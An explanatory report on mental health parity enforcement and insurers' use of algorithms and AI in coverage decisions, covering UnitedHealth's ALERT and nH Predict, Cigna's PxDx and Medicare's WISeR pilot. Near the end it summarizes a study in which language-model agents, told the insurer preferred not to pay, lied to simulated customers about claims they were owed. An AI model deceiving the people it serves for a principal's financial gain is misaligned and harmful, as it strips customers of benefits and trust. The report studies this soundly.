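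Medicaid enforcement had problems too. In March 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that CMS had not ensured that eight states followed the parity rules for Medicaid managed care. CMS told ProPublica that it took the findings seriously, and it issued new guidance to states that June. The findings can't establish a national rate of violations because auditors chose the eight states, but the report did find failures by the agencies responsible for checking the plans.

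States have imposed much larger penalties than the Labor Department can. In 2023 Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay California a $50 million fine and spend $150 million over five years on improvements, after the state found, among other problems, that patients waited too long for mental health care. The case rested on state law, and state insurance regulators generally cannot penalize self-insured plans in this way.

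### The objection that nobody knows what complies

Employers and insurers say they support parity but object to the test for nonquantitative treatment limits. A plan can calculate whether its copayments comply, but it has to judge whether its reasons for reviewing psychotherapy are "comparable" to its reasons for reviewing physical therapy, and two regulators might disagree. Bettelheim reported that the Business Group on Health, which represents large employers, sees continuing "uncertainty as to practical, reasonable steps to demonstrate compliance." Employers also complain that regulators can hold them responsible for clinician shortages they did not cause.

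In *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System* (2026), the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, which represents companies that manage mental health benefits, asks for safe harbors, meaning standards that would count as good-faith compliance if a plan met them. Possible standards include expanding the plan's network and showing that its prior authorization is no stricter for mental health care than for other medical care. The association also wants plans to be able to appeal before regulators take major action.

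The objection has merit. Money spent on consultants doesn't pay for treatment, and an employer that can't tell whether it complies may spend heavily on documents and still fail. Safe harbors could help if they depended on things that matter to patients, such as how long members wait for a first appointment. But if a plan could qualify just by adding names to its directory, it would have little reason to check whether those therapists were taking new patients.

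Insurers also point to progress. AHIP's *Summary of Key Comments on the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity* (2023), from the main insurance trade group, notes that commercial insurers' spending on mental health and addiction care had nearly doubled since 2013. The increase could reflect greater need, higher prices and the spread of video appointments as well as better coverage.

Patient groups agree that the test is vague but draw the opposite conclusion. In the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Coalition Provides Comments on the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act* (2023), a coalition argued that insurers could justify a restriction by describing how they had arrived at it, regardless of its effect on access. It wanted regulators to require data on results. This would make the test more concrete but would also hold plans responsible for gaps they only partly control.

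### The 2024 rule and the decision not to enforce it

The Biden administration sided with the patient groups and in 2023 proposed applying the two-thirds test to nonquantitative treatment limits as well. It dropped that idea after about 9,500 public comments, but the final rule of September 2024 required plans to collect data on how these limits affected access to care. If the data showed a material difference between mental health and medical care, the plan would have to take reasonable steps to address it. Plans would also have only ten business days to hand over a comparison.

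The ERISA Industry Committee, a group of large employers, sued over the rule in January 2025. Its central argument, according to Husch Blackwell's *What Constitutes Parity?*, is that the law requires plans to apply the same terms to mental and physical health care, but not to assess whether those terms affect mental health patients more. The group also called the rule impermissibly vague. Bloomberg Law's *Employer Group Sues Biden Agencies Over Mental Health Regulation* (2025) said the suit had a better chance because the Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

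No court has decided the question. The Trump administration asked for a pause while it reconsidered the rule, and the judge agreed on May 12, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Grants Freeze on Mental Health Parity Enforcement* (2025). Three days later the government announced that it would not enforce the rule's new parts until 18 months after a final decision in the case. Even if that decision came in January 2027, enforcement would not begin before July 2028. The 2008 act, the 2013 rule and the requirement to prepare written comparisons remain in force.

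In March 2026, the government told the court that it would not defend the rule (ERISA Industry Committee and Department of Health and Human Services, *Joint Status Report*, 2026). It promised to propose a replacement by December 31, 2026, with significant changes to the parts that employers had challenged. The suit was still pending in September, and employers were waiting for the proposal in mid-October.

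The Labor Department has meanwhile narrowed its enforcement. Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2026-01* (2026), issued in April, tells investigators to concentrate on the worst conduct and on conflicts of interest. A second bulletin, in September, named three priorities for parity, which Rosanes (2026), in *Mental health parity enforcement is live*, describes:

- exclusions of mental health treatments when the plan covers similar medical treatments
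- medical necessity standards and review, including prior authorization
- network adequacy, including rules for admitting clinicians and methods of setting their fees

These priorities cover most of the restrictions that survived the 2008 act, so the narrower focus won't necessarily weaken protection. A small staff may achieve more by pursuing a few serious violations than by correcting paperwork. But the department now has fewer investigators, and it still can't fine a plan for a parity violation or act directly against an insurer. Its earlier reports to Congress asked for those powers, but the latest did not. In June 2026 Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill that would let the department hold insurers accountable for parity violations and give it more money for enforcement.

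## The ALERT case: algorithms that limited therapy

United Behavioral Health, the UnitedHealth company in the Wit case, also does business as Optum. It used a set of algorithms called ALERT (Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment) to pick out therapy patients whose treatment looked unusual. Company staff then asked the patients' therapists to justify the treatment. Between 2018 and 2021, California, Massachusetts, New York and the Labor Department each used parity law against the program.

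### From suicide risk to visit counts

ALERT began as a way to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use. Ed Jones helped develop it as an executive at PacifiCare Behavioral Health, which later merged with United. ProPublica's *How UnitedHealth's Playbook for Limiting Mental Health Coverage Puts Countless Americans' Treatment at Risk* (2024) recounts how United repurposed it to find patients getting too much therapy. The 2008 parity act had ended visit limits, and checking each patient individually would have been slow and expensive. Jones told ProPublica that using ALERT to deny care was "perverting a process that was really pretty good."

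The Labor Department described the program in written answers to ProPublica. ALERT had more than 50 algorithms and covered all psychotherapy visits. Nine of the algorithms could lead to a denial, and four were based only on how often a patient had therapy. One of them flagged anyone who reached 21 visits in six months. A patient who started therapy in early January would reach that number in late May with weekly visits, or in mid-March with two visits a week.

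A "care advocate", a licensed mental health clinician employed by United, then contacted the therapist to discuss the treatment plan. If the advocate thought the treatment did not meet United's medical necessity guidelines, the therapist could agree to change it, for example by cutting the number of sessions, and no denial was recorded. If they could not agree, a reviewer with a doctorate decided whether the health plan would keep paying.

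Some algorithms used more than visit counts. United asked patients to fill out a questionnaire at their first visit and again around the third. Staff told California regulators that signs of progress could prompt a call to the therapist. Patients could decline the questionnaire, but United still checked their claims. ProPublica found that therapists also drew attention if they worked more than eight hours a day, saw patients on weekends or gave most clients the same diagnosis.

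This kind of screening had a reasonable justification. ALERT flagged up to 15 percent of outpatients, whereas many insurers required approval for anyone to continue outpatient treatment. A therapist who gives every client the same diagnosis may be careless or dishonest. But a visit count can't distinguish a patient who no longer needs therapy from one who is too ill to manage with less, and patients who go twice a week are often the sickest.

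### What regulators alleged about the reviews

The most serious claims come from the regulators' court filings, as ProPublica reported them. United denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Regulators alleged that:

- United paid care advocates bonuses based partly on how many cases they handled.
- It pushed them to change the treatment or refer the therapist to peer review in 20 percent of cases, and at one point they were referring 40 percent.
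- Peer reviews tended to last less than 12 minutes, in which the therapist had to give a "clear and compelling" reason to continue.
- From 2013 through 2020, United denied more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York alone, worth $8 million.
- United calculated that it saved about $330 per member each time it used the program.

At the New York average of about $235 a session, $330 is the price of fewer than two sessions, but the total savings could still be large. Suppose a plan had 100,000 people in outpatient therapy and ALERT flagged 15,000 of them. At $330 per flagged case, the plan would save about $5 million. If advocates referred 20 percent of the cases for peer review, the reviews would take about 600 hours at 12 minutes each, less than four months' work for one psychologist. The advocates' calls would add to the cost. Reviewing single therapy sessions by hand usually loses money,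 but ALERT directed staff to patients who were likely to have many more sessions.

A 20 percent target could also lead advocates to press the wrong patients. If only 10 percent of flagged patients could do as well with less therapy, at least half of the patients an advocate pressed to meet the target would need their treatment. Seven former employees described similar pressure to ProPublica. Several said they rarely saw inappropriate care and mostly questioned treatment because it had passed a set number of sessions. They spoke anonymously and may not have been typical, but their accounts are consistent with the alleged targets.

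Regulators did not address in their filings whether the denied sessions met medical guidelines, and the parity test did not require them to. ProPublica reported that some patients were hospitalized after losing coverage, but that does not establish that the denials were the cause. The case therefore can't show how much of the lost therapy would have helped.

### California and Massachusetts

California acted first. Its Department of Managed Health Care compared 140 review files from United's HMO in the state and interviewed the HMO's staff for its *Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation* (2018). Five of the six files on mental health office visits involved ALERT, while eight of the 14 files on medical office visits showed automatic approval. Six files are a very small sample, but it mattered more that the staff acknowledged United was in effect using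 claims to conduct utilization review. For medical care, United used claims to find patients who had missed preventive care or could benefit from extra help, not to question their treatment.

United replied that it required no prior authorization for routine therapy, which was even less strict than automatic approval. This was a fair point about starting treatment, but ALERT could still end coverage later. The HMO agreed to tell Optum to stop using ALERT to judge medical necessity. According to the replies collected in ProPublica's *Full state responses mental health parity* (2024), the department later confirmed that Optum had stopped, and it imposed no penalty.

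Massachusetts pursued Optum and Harvard Pilgrim, an insurer that had hired Optum to manage its mental health benefits. The 2020 *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office let Optum keep using ALERT for Harvard Pilgrim but barred it from denying routine therapy or medication visits. Optum also had to let therapists answer in writing instead of by phone, and to wait at least six months before reviewing the same patient again. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The agreement was one of a group of settlements in which seven companies together paid $1 million, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Healey, 7 firms sign $1M mental health parity deal*.

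The Massachusetts terms still allowed an algorithm to prompt a conversation about treatment that was not working, which was the part of ALERT that might help patients. They also defined ALERT as any algorithm-based process for reviewing routine outpatient care, "however named", so Optum could not avoid the agreement by renaming the program.

### New York, the Labor Department and the money

The U.S. Department of Labor (2021) and New York's attorney general filed complaints against United on August 11, 2021, after investigations that began around 2016. United settled with both at the same time. New York alleged that United used a milder program that was much less likely to lead to denials for some other types of care, and had no comparable review for others, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth to Pay $15.7M to Settle Mental Health Benefits Parity Case* (2021).

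The settlements also covered a second practice. The Hospitalist reported that United had cut the amount it allowed for out-of-network therapy by 25 percent for psychologists and 35 percent for therapists with master's degrees. Published totals differ partly because some combine the two practices.

| Amount reported | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| $13.6 million | Payments to members: $2.5 million for the Labor Department's claims, $1.1 million for New York's and $10 million for a private class action |
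| $15.6 or $15.7 million | The same payments plus $2,084,249 in penalties, or $15.68 million before rounding |
| $14.3 million | New York's first estimate of payments to consumers |
| More than $4 million | Restitution and penalties for ALERT alone |

The American Hospital Association's *DOL sues UnitedHealthcare over mental health coverage* (2021) breaks down the $13.6 million, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* lists the penalties. Newsday reported New York's figure of $14.3 million, including $9 million for New Yorkers. That is more than the sum of the three parts, and New York later used the $13.6 million total. By May 2022 the administrator had paid out $13.6 million, almost $8 million of it to New Yorkers, according to Becker's *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare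 coverage*.

ProPublica's figure of more than $4 million makes sense if the private class action concerned only the fee cuts, as The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare's Recent Parity Settlements* indicates. In that case, members received at most $3.6 million because of ALERT. Even if all the penalties were also for ALERT, the program cost United no more than $5.7 million in the settlements, less than the $8 million in therapy that regulators said the company had denied in New York alone. Legal fees and bad publicity added to the cost, but the settlement payments alone would not have made the program unprofitable.

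United agreed to stop using ALERT to limit or deny care in the plans covered by the settlements. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth to Pay $14.3M in 'Landmark' Settlement Over Mental Health Parity Law* (2021) reported that United admitted no wrongdoing and that a spokesperson said the company no longer used the practices. The Labor Department later said it had determined that United broke the law, but thought repaying members mattered more than winning a court finding.

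The California findings led to no penalty, but they may still have had a lasting effect. In *Ryan S. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let a patient pursue a parity claim over United's review of outpatient treatment. He had cited a California agency's report, apparently the 2018 one. The court did not require him to show that United had treated his own medical claims differently, which would have been hard without access to United's records.

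### The program that replaced ALERT

In November 2024, ProPublica reported that United had "quietly rebranded" ALERT as Outpatient Care Engagement. Internal documents described a program that used claims and clinical data to find patients with unusually frequent or intensive treatment. It flagged up to 10 percent of cases. A former ALERT director ran it, and care advocates called therapists from the same phone number, using nearly the same script.

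The threshold had changed only slightly. The new program flagged patients with more than 30 sessions in eight months, or with two sessions a week for at least six weeks. Someone in weekly therapy could miss three weeks in eight months and still be flagged.

The program focused on plans that the earlier settlements did not cover. Optum used "consultation" reviews, intended as conversations with the therapist, for about 20 state Medicaid programs. It used stricter medical necessity reviews for psychological testing and for a therapy for autistic children in Medicaid plans in about 20 states. It also used these stricter reviews for routine therapy for people with both Medicare and Medicaid in about 18 states and Washington, DC. Medicaid insurers often work under capitation. United estimated that its strategy for unusual cases would contribute to savings of up to $52 million.

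ProPublica also found a target of 160 reviews per employee, which staff exceeded with 180. That target was for the number of reviews, whereas regulators had accused United of setting a target for changing or referring cases under ALERT.

Optum (2024) answered that the new program was "separate and distinct" from ALERT and complied with parity law. It said one part of the program consists of voluntary conversations with therapists and can't lead to a denial. The other part reviews the medical necessity of "non-routine" outpatient services, which do not include ordinary psychotherapy. Tennessee's Medicaid agency defended this second part, saying that Optum reviews only the 3 to 10 percent of psychosocial rehabilitation cases that stand out, while comparable medical services that are subject to review are reviewed in every case. If that is accurate, the algorithm spares most of these patients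 a review that patients receiving the comparable medical services face.

Some therapists' experiences do not fit Optum's description. Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, was seeing two patients with dissociative identity disorder twice a week, both covered by a plan for people with Medicare and Medicaid. A care advocate left a message saying the case would go to peer review if Bracht did not respond within a week, and reviewers pressed for an end date for the therapy. In Virginia, a call about a Medicaid patient in 2022 led to an audit of an entire practice. United demanded about $20,000 back, then halved the amount after the owners contested it. These are individual accounts, but a therapist who hears of such an audit may shorten treatment even if the next call is voluntary.

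The California Department of Managed Health Care's *UnitedHealthcare of California Behavioral Health Investigation Report* later identified 11 violations of state law in United's mental health coverage. The department had told ProPublica it was not aware of the Outpatient Care Engagement program in California.

### Clinicians made every denial

Under ALERT, a licensed clinician spoke with the therapist, and then a reviewer with a doctorate made the final decision. A rule that only a clinician may deny care would therefore not have stopped the program. The algorithms determined which patients were reviewed, and, if the allegations are true, managers decided how many cases should end in a change or a referral and gave reviewers little time for each case. To protect patients, a regulator would have had to examine those choices as well as who made the final decision.

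The algorithms could be simple. Any insurer with a claims database can count visits, so others could easily copy the program, though one company's record may not show how common such programs are. Better software might identify a suicidal patient who needs two sessions a week, or another patient whose treatment has stalled. It might also predict which therapists will give in without an appeal. The company used ALERT both to find people in danger and to cut back therapy.

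Each remedy covered only the plans its regulator had authority over. California's applied to an HMO with fewer than 500,000 members, and Massachusetts's to people insured by Harvard Pilgrim. The 2021 settlement covered self-insured employer plans nationwide, but insured plans only in New York. Meanwhile, United ran Medicaid plans or benefits for more than 6 million people in about two dozen states. When it bid for Medicaid work in Minnesota, it described ALERT as a way to find patients getting too much or too little care. The state's human services department, which signed a contract that began in 2022, told ProPublica it had not known that other regulators had investigated the program.

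## What is known about AI in insurers' coverage decisions

Much of what people call AI in health insurance is a set of fixed rules, like most of the ALERT program. A programmer writes a condition, such as more than 20 therapy visits in six months, and the software applies it to every claim. A predictive model instead learns from the records of earlier patients, and might estimate that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, can summarize a long medical record, compare it with an insurer's criteria or draft a denial letter.

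| System | Kind of software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT (United) | Mostly fixed rules | Picks out therapy patients for review |
| PxDx (Cigna) | Fixed rules | Finds claims where the diagnosis does not match the treatment |
| nH Predict (naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company) | Predictive model | Estimates how long a patient will need nursing care |
| Systems in Medicare's WISeR pilot | Mostly undisclosed | Help reviewers decide whether Medicare will pay |
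| Letter and appeal writers | Generative AI | Draft requests and appeals for clinicians and patients |

A patient or regulator who obtains a fixed rule can challenge it. A predictive model produces a number with little explanation, and generative AI can produce a fluent explanation that is wrong.

### How many insurers use AI

The best figures come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators. Of 93 large health insurers in 16 states, 84 percent used AI for some operational purpose. Fewer used it to decide on coverage. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent used it for prior authorization, 44 percent for deciding claims, and 56 percent for utilization management in a broad sense. These percentages are two years old, and they count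 insurers, so they do not show how many decisions AI affected or whether it mostly sped up approvals or led to denials.

Mello and three Stanford colleagues published their full study in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They reviewed what vendors sell and drew on their ethical assessments of AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. Tools for insurers often check whether a request meets the criteria for approval, recommend a decision and write the letter.

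*When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) makes a good case for automating approvals. It reports that Medicare Advantage insurers granted over 93 percent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023. Software could approve the obvious cases at once and leave reviewers more time for the rest. It could also catch missing paperwork before a clinic submits a request.

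Mello and colleagues worry most that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" by making reviews cheaper. A model that learns from an insurer's past decisions will also learn the mistakes in them. If reviewers wrongly refused residential treatment for years, the model may treat those refusals as correct. A reviewer who starts from an AI summary recommending denial may also read the file less critically. The researchers therefore want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals and that clinicians judge harder cases without an AI summary, even if this saves less time.

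These arguments are mostly about what could go wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that evidence on how the tools perform is scarce. Outsiders often don't know when an insurer has used an AI tool, and fewer than a quarter of insurers tell clinicians when they have. One large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many to oversee properly.

### nH Predict and the length of nursing care

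UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019 for Medicare Advantage members who go to a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The model compares a patient's age, diagnosis and physical abilities with those of past patients to predict how many days of care the patient will need and when they can go home.

Such a forecast can help a family prepare, but managers may treat it as a limit. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. For stays predicted to last 17 days on average, 1 percent is about four hours. No model can forecast recovery that precisely, so staff could meet the target only by basing the end of coverage on the prediction. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that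 the tool only guides providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

A Senate subcommittee's 2024 report gives the most detailed figures on denials. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

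The timing is consistent with nH Predict having led to more denials, but does not prove that it did. The subcommittee counted refusals of requests for care, while nH Predict estimates how long care should last. naviHealth also took over much of the review work in this period, and its staff and procedures may have mattered more than its model. The overall denial rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to a company declaration. The pandemic also disrupted nursing care in these years.

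The same Senate report found that Humana denied requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall denial rate. This figure appears to be the source of a claim that researchers sometimes repeat, that AI may raise insurers' denial rates as much as 16-fold. The figure compares kinds of care and does not measure the effect of AI.

### The Lokken lawsuit and the 90 percent figure

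In November 2023 the families of Gene Lokken and other Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota. According to Ziegler, they allege that the company used AI in place of medical professionals and overrode physicians' judgment.

The 90 percent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the families' complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed denials won more than 90 percent of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If both numbers are right, successful appeals establish a mistake in fewer than two of every 1,000 denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. The figure also doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the model's predictions. Measuring that would require comparing the predicted number of days with the number each patient turned out to need.

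The lawsuit may not settle that question either. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that United broke its contract with members. United's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the case depends on who made the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered United to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, on its internal AI review board, and on how it evaluated and paid staff who recommended when care should end (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, 2026). The court did not require United to produce the model's data, rules or source code. Without them, outside experts will struggle to test the model's accuracy.

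The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were arguing about damages. One measure the plaintiffs propose is how much members overpaid for insurance that did not provide what they were promised. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), an August filing, the plaintiffs object that United waited too long to raise the defense that courts can't second-guess rates filed with a regulator.

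### PxDx and denials in bulk

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna will pay for the treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) summarizes the accusation that doctors used a bulk electronic signature to reject claims without opening patients' files.

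ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of the doctor's time costs five cents, so denying almost any claim would save Cigna more than that.

Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, helps pay doctors faster, and applies to claims for care patients have already received. A fixed list can be a sensible way to stop payment for a test that is useless for a given condition. It works badly when a doctor has an unusual but good reason to order the test, because a 1.2-second review is too short to discover that reason.

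Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (May 2026) reported that class actions over insurers' algorithms were still moving through the courts. It also described a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need. As at Cigna, the alleged harm did not require sophisticated software. The administrator settled by setting up a fund to compensate members.

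### How Medicare pays WISeR's reviewers

The largest public trial of AI-assisted review is in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the government began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 41 types of service that officials consider vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The services include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can either ask a private company for advance approval or let it review the claim before Medicare pays. The government encourages the companies to use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

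The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. To calculate that share, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, starts from a regional benchmark price for each service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The Government Accountability Office found that the calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

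Suppose a company's share for one procedure is $500. The company earns that amount if it denies the request, and nothing if it approves the request or the patient wins an appeal. If patients overturn one denial in ten, the company averages $450 per denial. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS, so the company would still average at least $405 per denial.

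CMS does not think this rewards wrongful denials. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agency believes the companies have reason to get each decision right the first time, because CMS monitors denials and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot. The threat of removal could matter more than the quality score, since a removed company would lose all its future income from the pilot. But the threat works only if CMS can tell wrongful denials from justified ones, which is harder because few patients appeal.

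### What happened in WISeR's first months

The pilot began with long delays. By early February the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that the company had sent no decision letters at all. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reported that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous", while officials defended prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The companies mostly blamed the rushed start for the problems.

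Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The one in Washington denied more than it approved, a far higher denial rate than in Medicare Advantage. But officials chose these services because they suspected overuse, so a high denial rate does not by itself show that the reviewers were wrong.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those in the rest of the country, before and after the launch. The table shows the results reported in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, as changes relative to the other states.

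| Service | First six months | January–March | April–June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other services in the pilot | About −20% | −21% | −18% |

Use of services that officials had planned to include but dropped before the launch did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the pilot caused the decline. For the injections, the pilot's effect was partly to hold back growth, as use fell by 7 percent in the pilot states but rose by 14 percent elsewhere, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employer coverage, argues that requiring approval for elective procedures that lack clear evidence of benefit saves money and protects patients from side effects.

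Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the patients who went without these services needed them. Some of the early decline may reflect care delayed by backlogs. Doctors may also have learned what to write on the forms, which would explain why the effect on injections shrank by more than half. Barnett suggested that prior authorization might end up creating a lot of work while barely changing who gets care.

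The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the pilot introduced review where there had been almost none. Review by nurses using paper forms might have had the same effect. In Ohio, the company told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. If it did so, any early decline there came from paperwork, delay or doctors' expectations, much like the sentinel effect in therapy.

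KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted only modest savings in the model's first year, because the services it covers account for a small share of Medicare spending. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of the pilot.

### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have begun to test whether generative AI could do a reviewer's job. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a 1,290-document handbook and 75 simulated tasks from clinics, insurers and programs that coordinate patients' care. For an insurer's task, the agent had to take in a request, check the plan's policy, move the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision.

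The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41 percent of the insurer tasks per attempt and 28 percent of all tasks. An agent that reached the right decision still failed if it got a required document wrong, so the failure rate is not the share of patients it would have wrongly refused. The results date from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

Models did better when they only had to apply written criteria. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on 222 cases based on South Korea's coverage rules for cancer drugs. The models were right in 78 to 89 percent of cases overall, but when a case lacked the information needed for a decision, they recognized this only 45 to 70 percent of the time. A human reviewer should phone the doctor in such cases, but a model that doesn't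 notice the gap may refuse the drug or approve it without grounds.

Missing information can also let irrelevant facts influence a decision. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, play an insurance reviewer choosing between two operations for patients with the same tongue cancer. Given few clinical details, it approved the more complex operation for 73 percent of 30-year-old Asian men and 30 percent of 30-year-old Black men. The bias did not always disadvantage Black patients. When the researchers varied only race and wealth, the model approved that operation for 57 percent of wealthy Black patients but 24 percent of wealthy white patients.

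The differences by race almost disappeared when the researchers described the tumor and added that the complex operation was expected to give better results. Approval then rose to 98–100 percent for every racial group. It stayed lower for people with a history of substance use, at 77 percent for heavy drinkers and 60 percent for people who used illegal drugs. More detailed requests may therefore not protect people with addictions from biased decisions.

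An insurer's financial interest could also influence a model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents in eight areas, including health insurance claims. Each model first had to show that it knew what the customer was owed. The researchers then told it that the company would prefer not to pay, without telling it to lie. On average, the models made false claims to customers in about a quarter of these cases, and in about 69 percent of cases when told to lie.

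The models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, even when instructed to, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases because of the incentive alone, without being told to. An insurer could therefore change how honestly its agent treats members by choosing another model. The experiment used simulated customers and did not involve judging medical necessity, so it can't show how these models would behave as clinical reviewers.

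### Clinics and patients use AI too

Clinicians use generative AI to write the requests that insurers review. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models wrote letters for 45 invented patients and scored above 97 percent on a physician-validated checklist. The researchers found no made-up clinical facts, but the letters left out administrative details that insurers ask for, which a clinic's own software would have to supply. Patients can get similar help with appeals. POZ describes two services. A free assistant from the nonprofit Counterforce Health analyzes a denial letter and checks it against the patient's policy. Sheer Health, a company, explains bills for free and charges to handle disputes.

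More appeals would correct some wrongful denials and make denying care somewhat less profitable, but insurers can also use AI to answer them.

AI can also raise costs through billing. KFF notes that software that records a visit and writes the notes can help a clinic use billing codes that pay more. Suppose this software adds $30 to each of 1,000 bills, and the insurer spends $1 checking each bill and reverses a third of the increases. The clinic gains about $20,000, the insurer pays about $21,000 more, and patients get the same care. Some of the higher codes might be correct if doctors used to forget to record work they had done.

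No published study has measured whether clinics' and insurers' AI tools cancel each other out in practice. The nearest thing to a test is a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents handled requests from the clinic through to the insurer's decision. The best clinic agents completed none of these cases, which shows only that agents in early 2026 were not ready to do the whole job unaided.

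### What insurers say and what they have not published

Insurers say that AI speeds up approvals and that clinicians still decide on denials. Both claims have some support. Wu and colleagues cite insurers' reports that AI has cut decision times from several days to less than 24 hours. In the industry's 2025 pledge on prior authorization, many insurers promised that medical professionals would review denials made for clinical reasons. But *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, July 2026) reported that some of them had chosen not to sign an update to the pledge. A clinician's signature also offers little protection if the clinician spends 1.2 seconds on each file or has to stay within 1 percent of a forecast.

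Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being "wrongfully vilified" but have not shared information that would show AI is helping their members. No public data compare how often an insurer denies similar requests with and without AI, how many of those denials are mistakes, or what happens to the patients. The Senate's figures cover years when much else changed at UnitedHealthcare, and the WISeR study compares review with no review.

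Insurers could run the missing comparison. They could randomly assign similar requests, half to reviewers who use an AI tool and half to reviewers who don't, have independent clinicians check a sample of decisions from each group, and follow the patients for several months. CMS could require the same comparison in WISeR. In June 2026 the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for simpler figures from each pilot state, including how many requests the companies had approved, refused or dismissed and how often patients appealed.

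### Mental health claims

Even less is known about AI in decisions on mental health care. ALERT is still the best-documented case, and it relied largely on counting visits. nH Predict applies to nursing care, and WISeR does not cover psychotherapy or psychiatric hospital stays. The tests of language models as reviewers dealt mostly with physical illness.

When reviewers decide whether a patient with depression needs another ten sessions, they rely less on scans and laboratory results than on the therapist's account, and therapists often keep notes short to protect privacy. Many requests will therefore have gaps, and the models in the Korean study handled such cases worst. GPT-4o was also less likely to approve surgery for people with a history of drug use, which gives insurers a reason to test a model for bias before using it to review addiction treatment.

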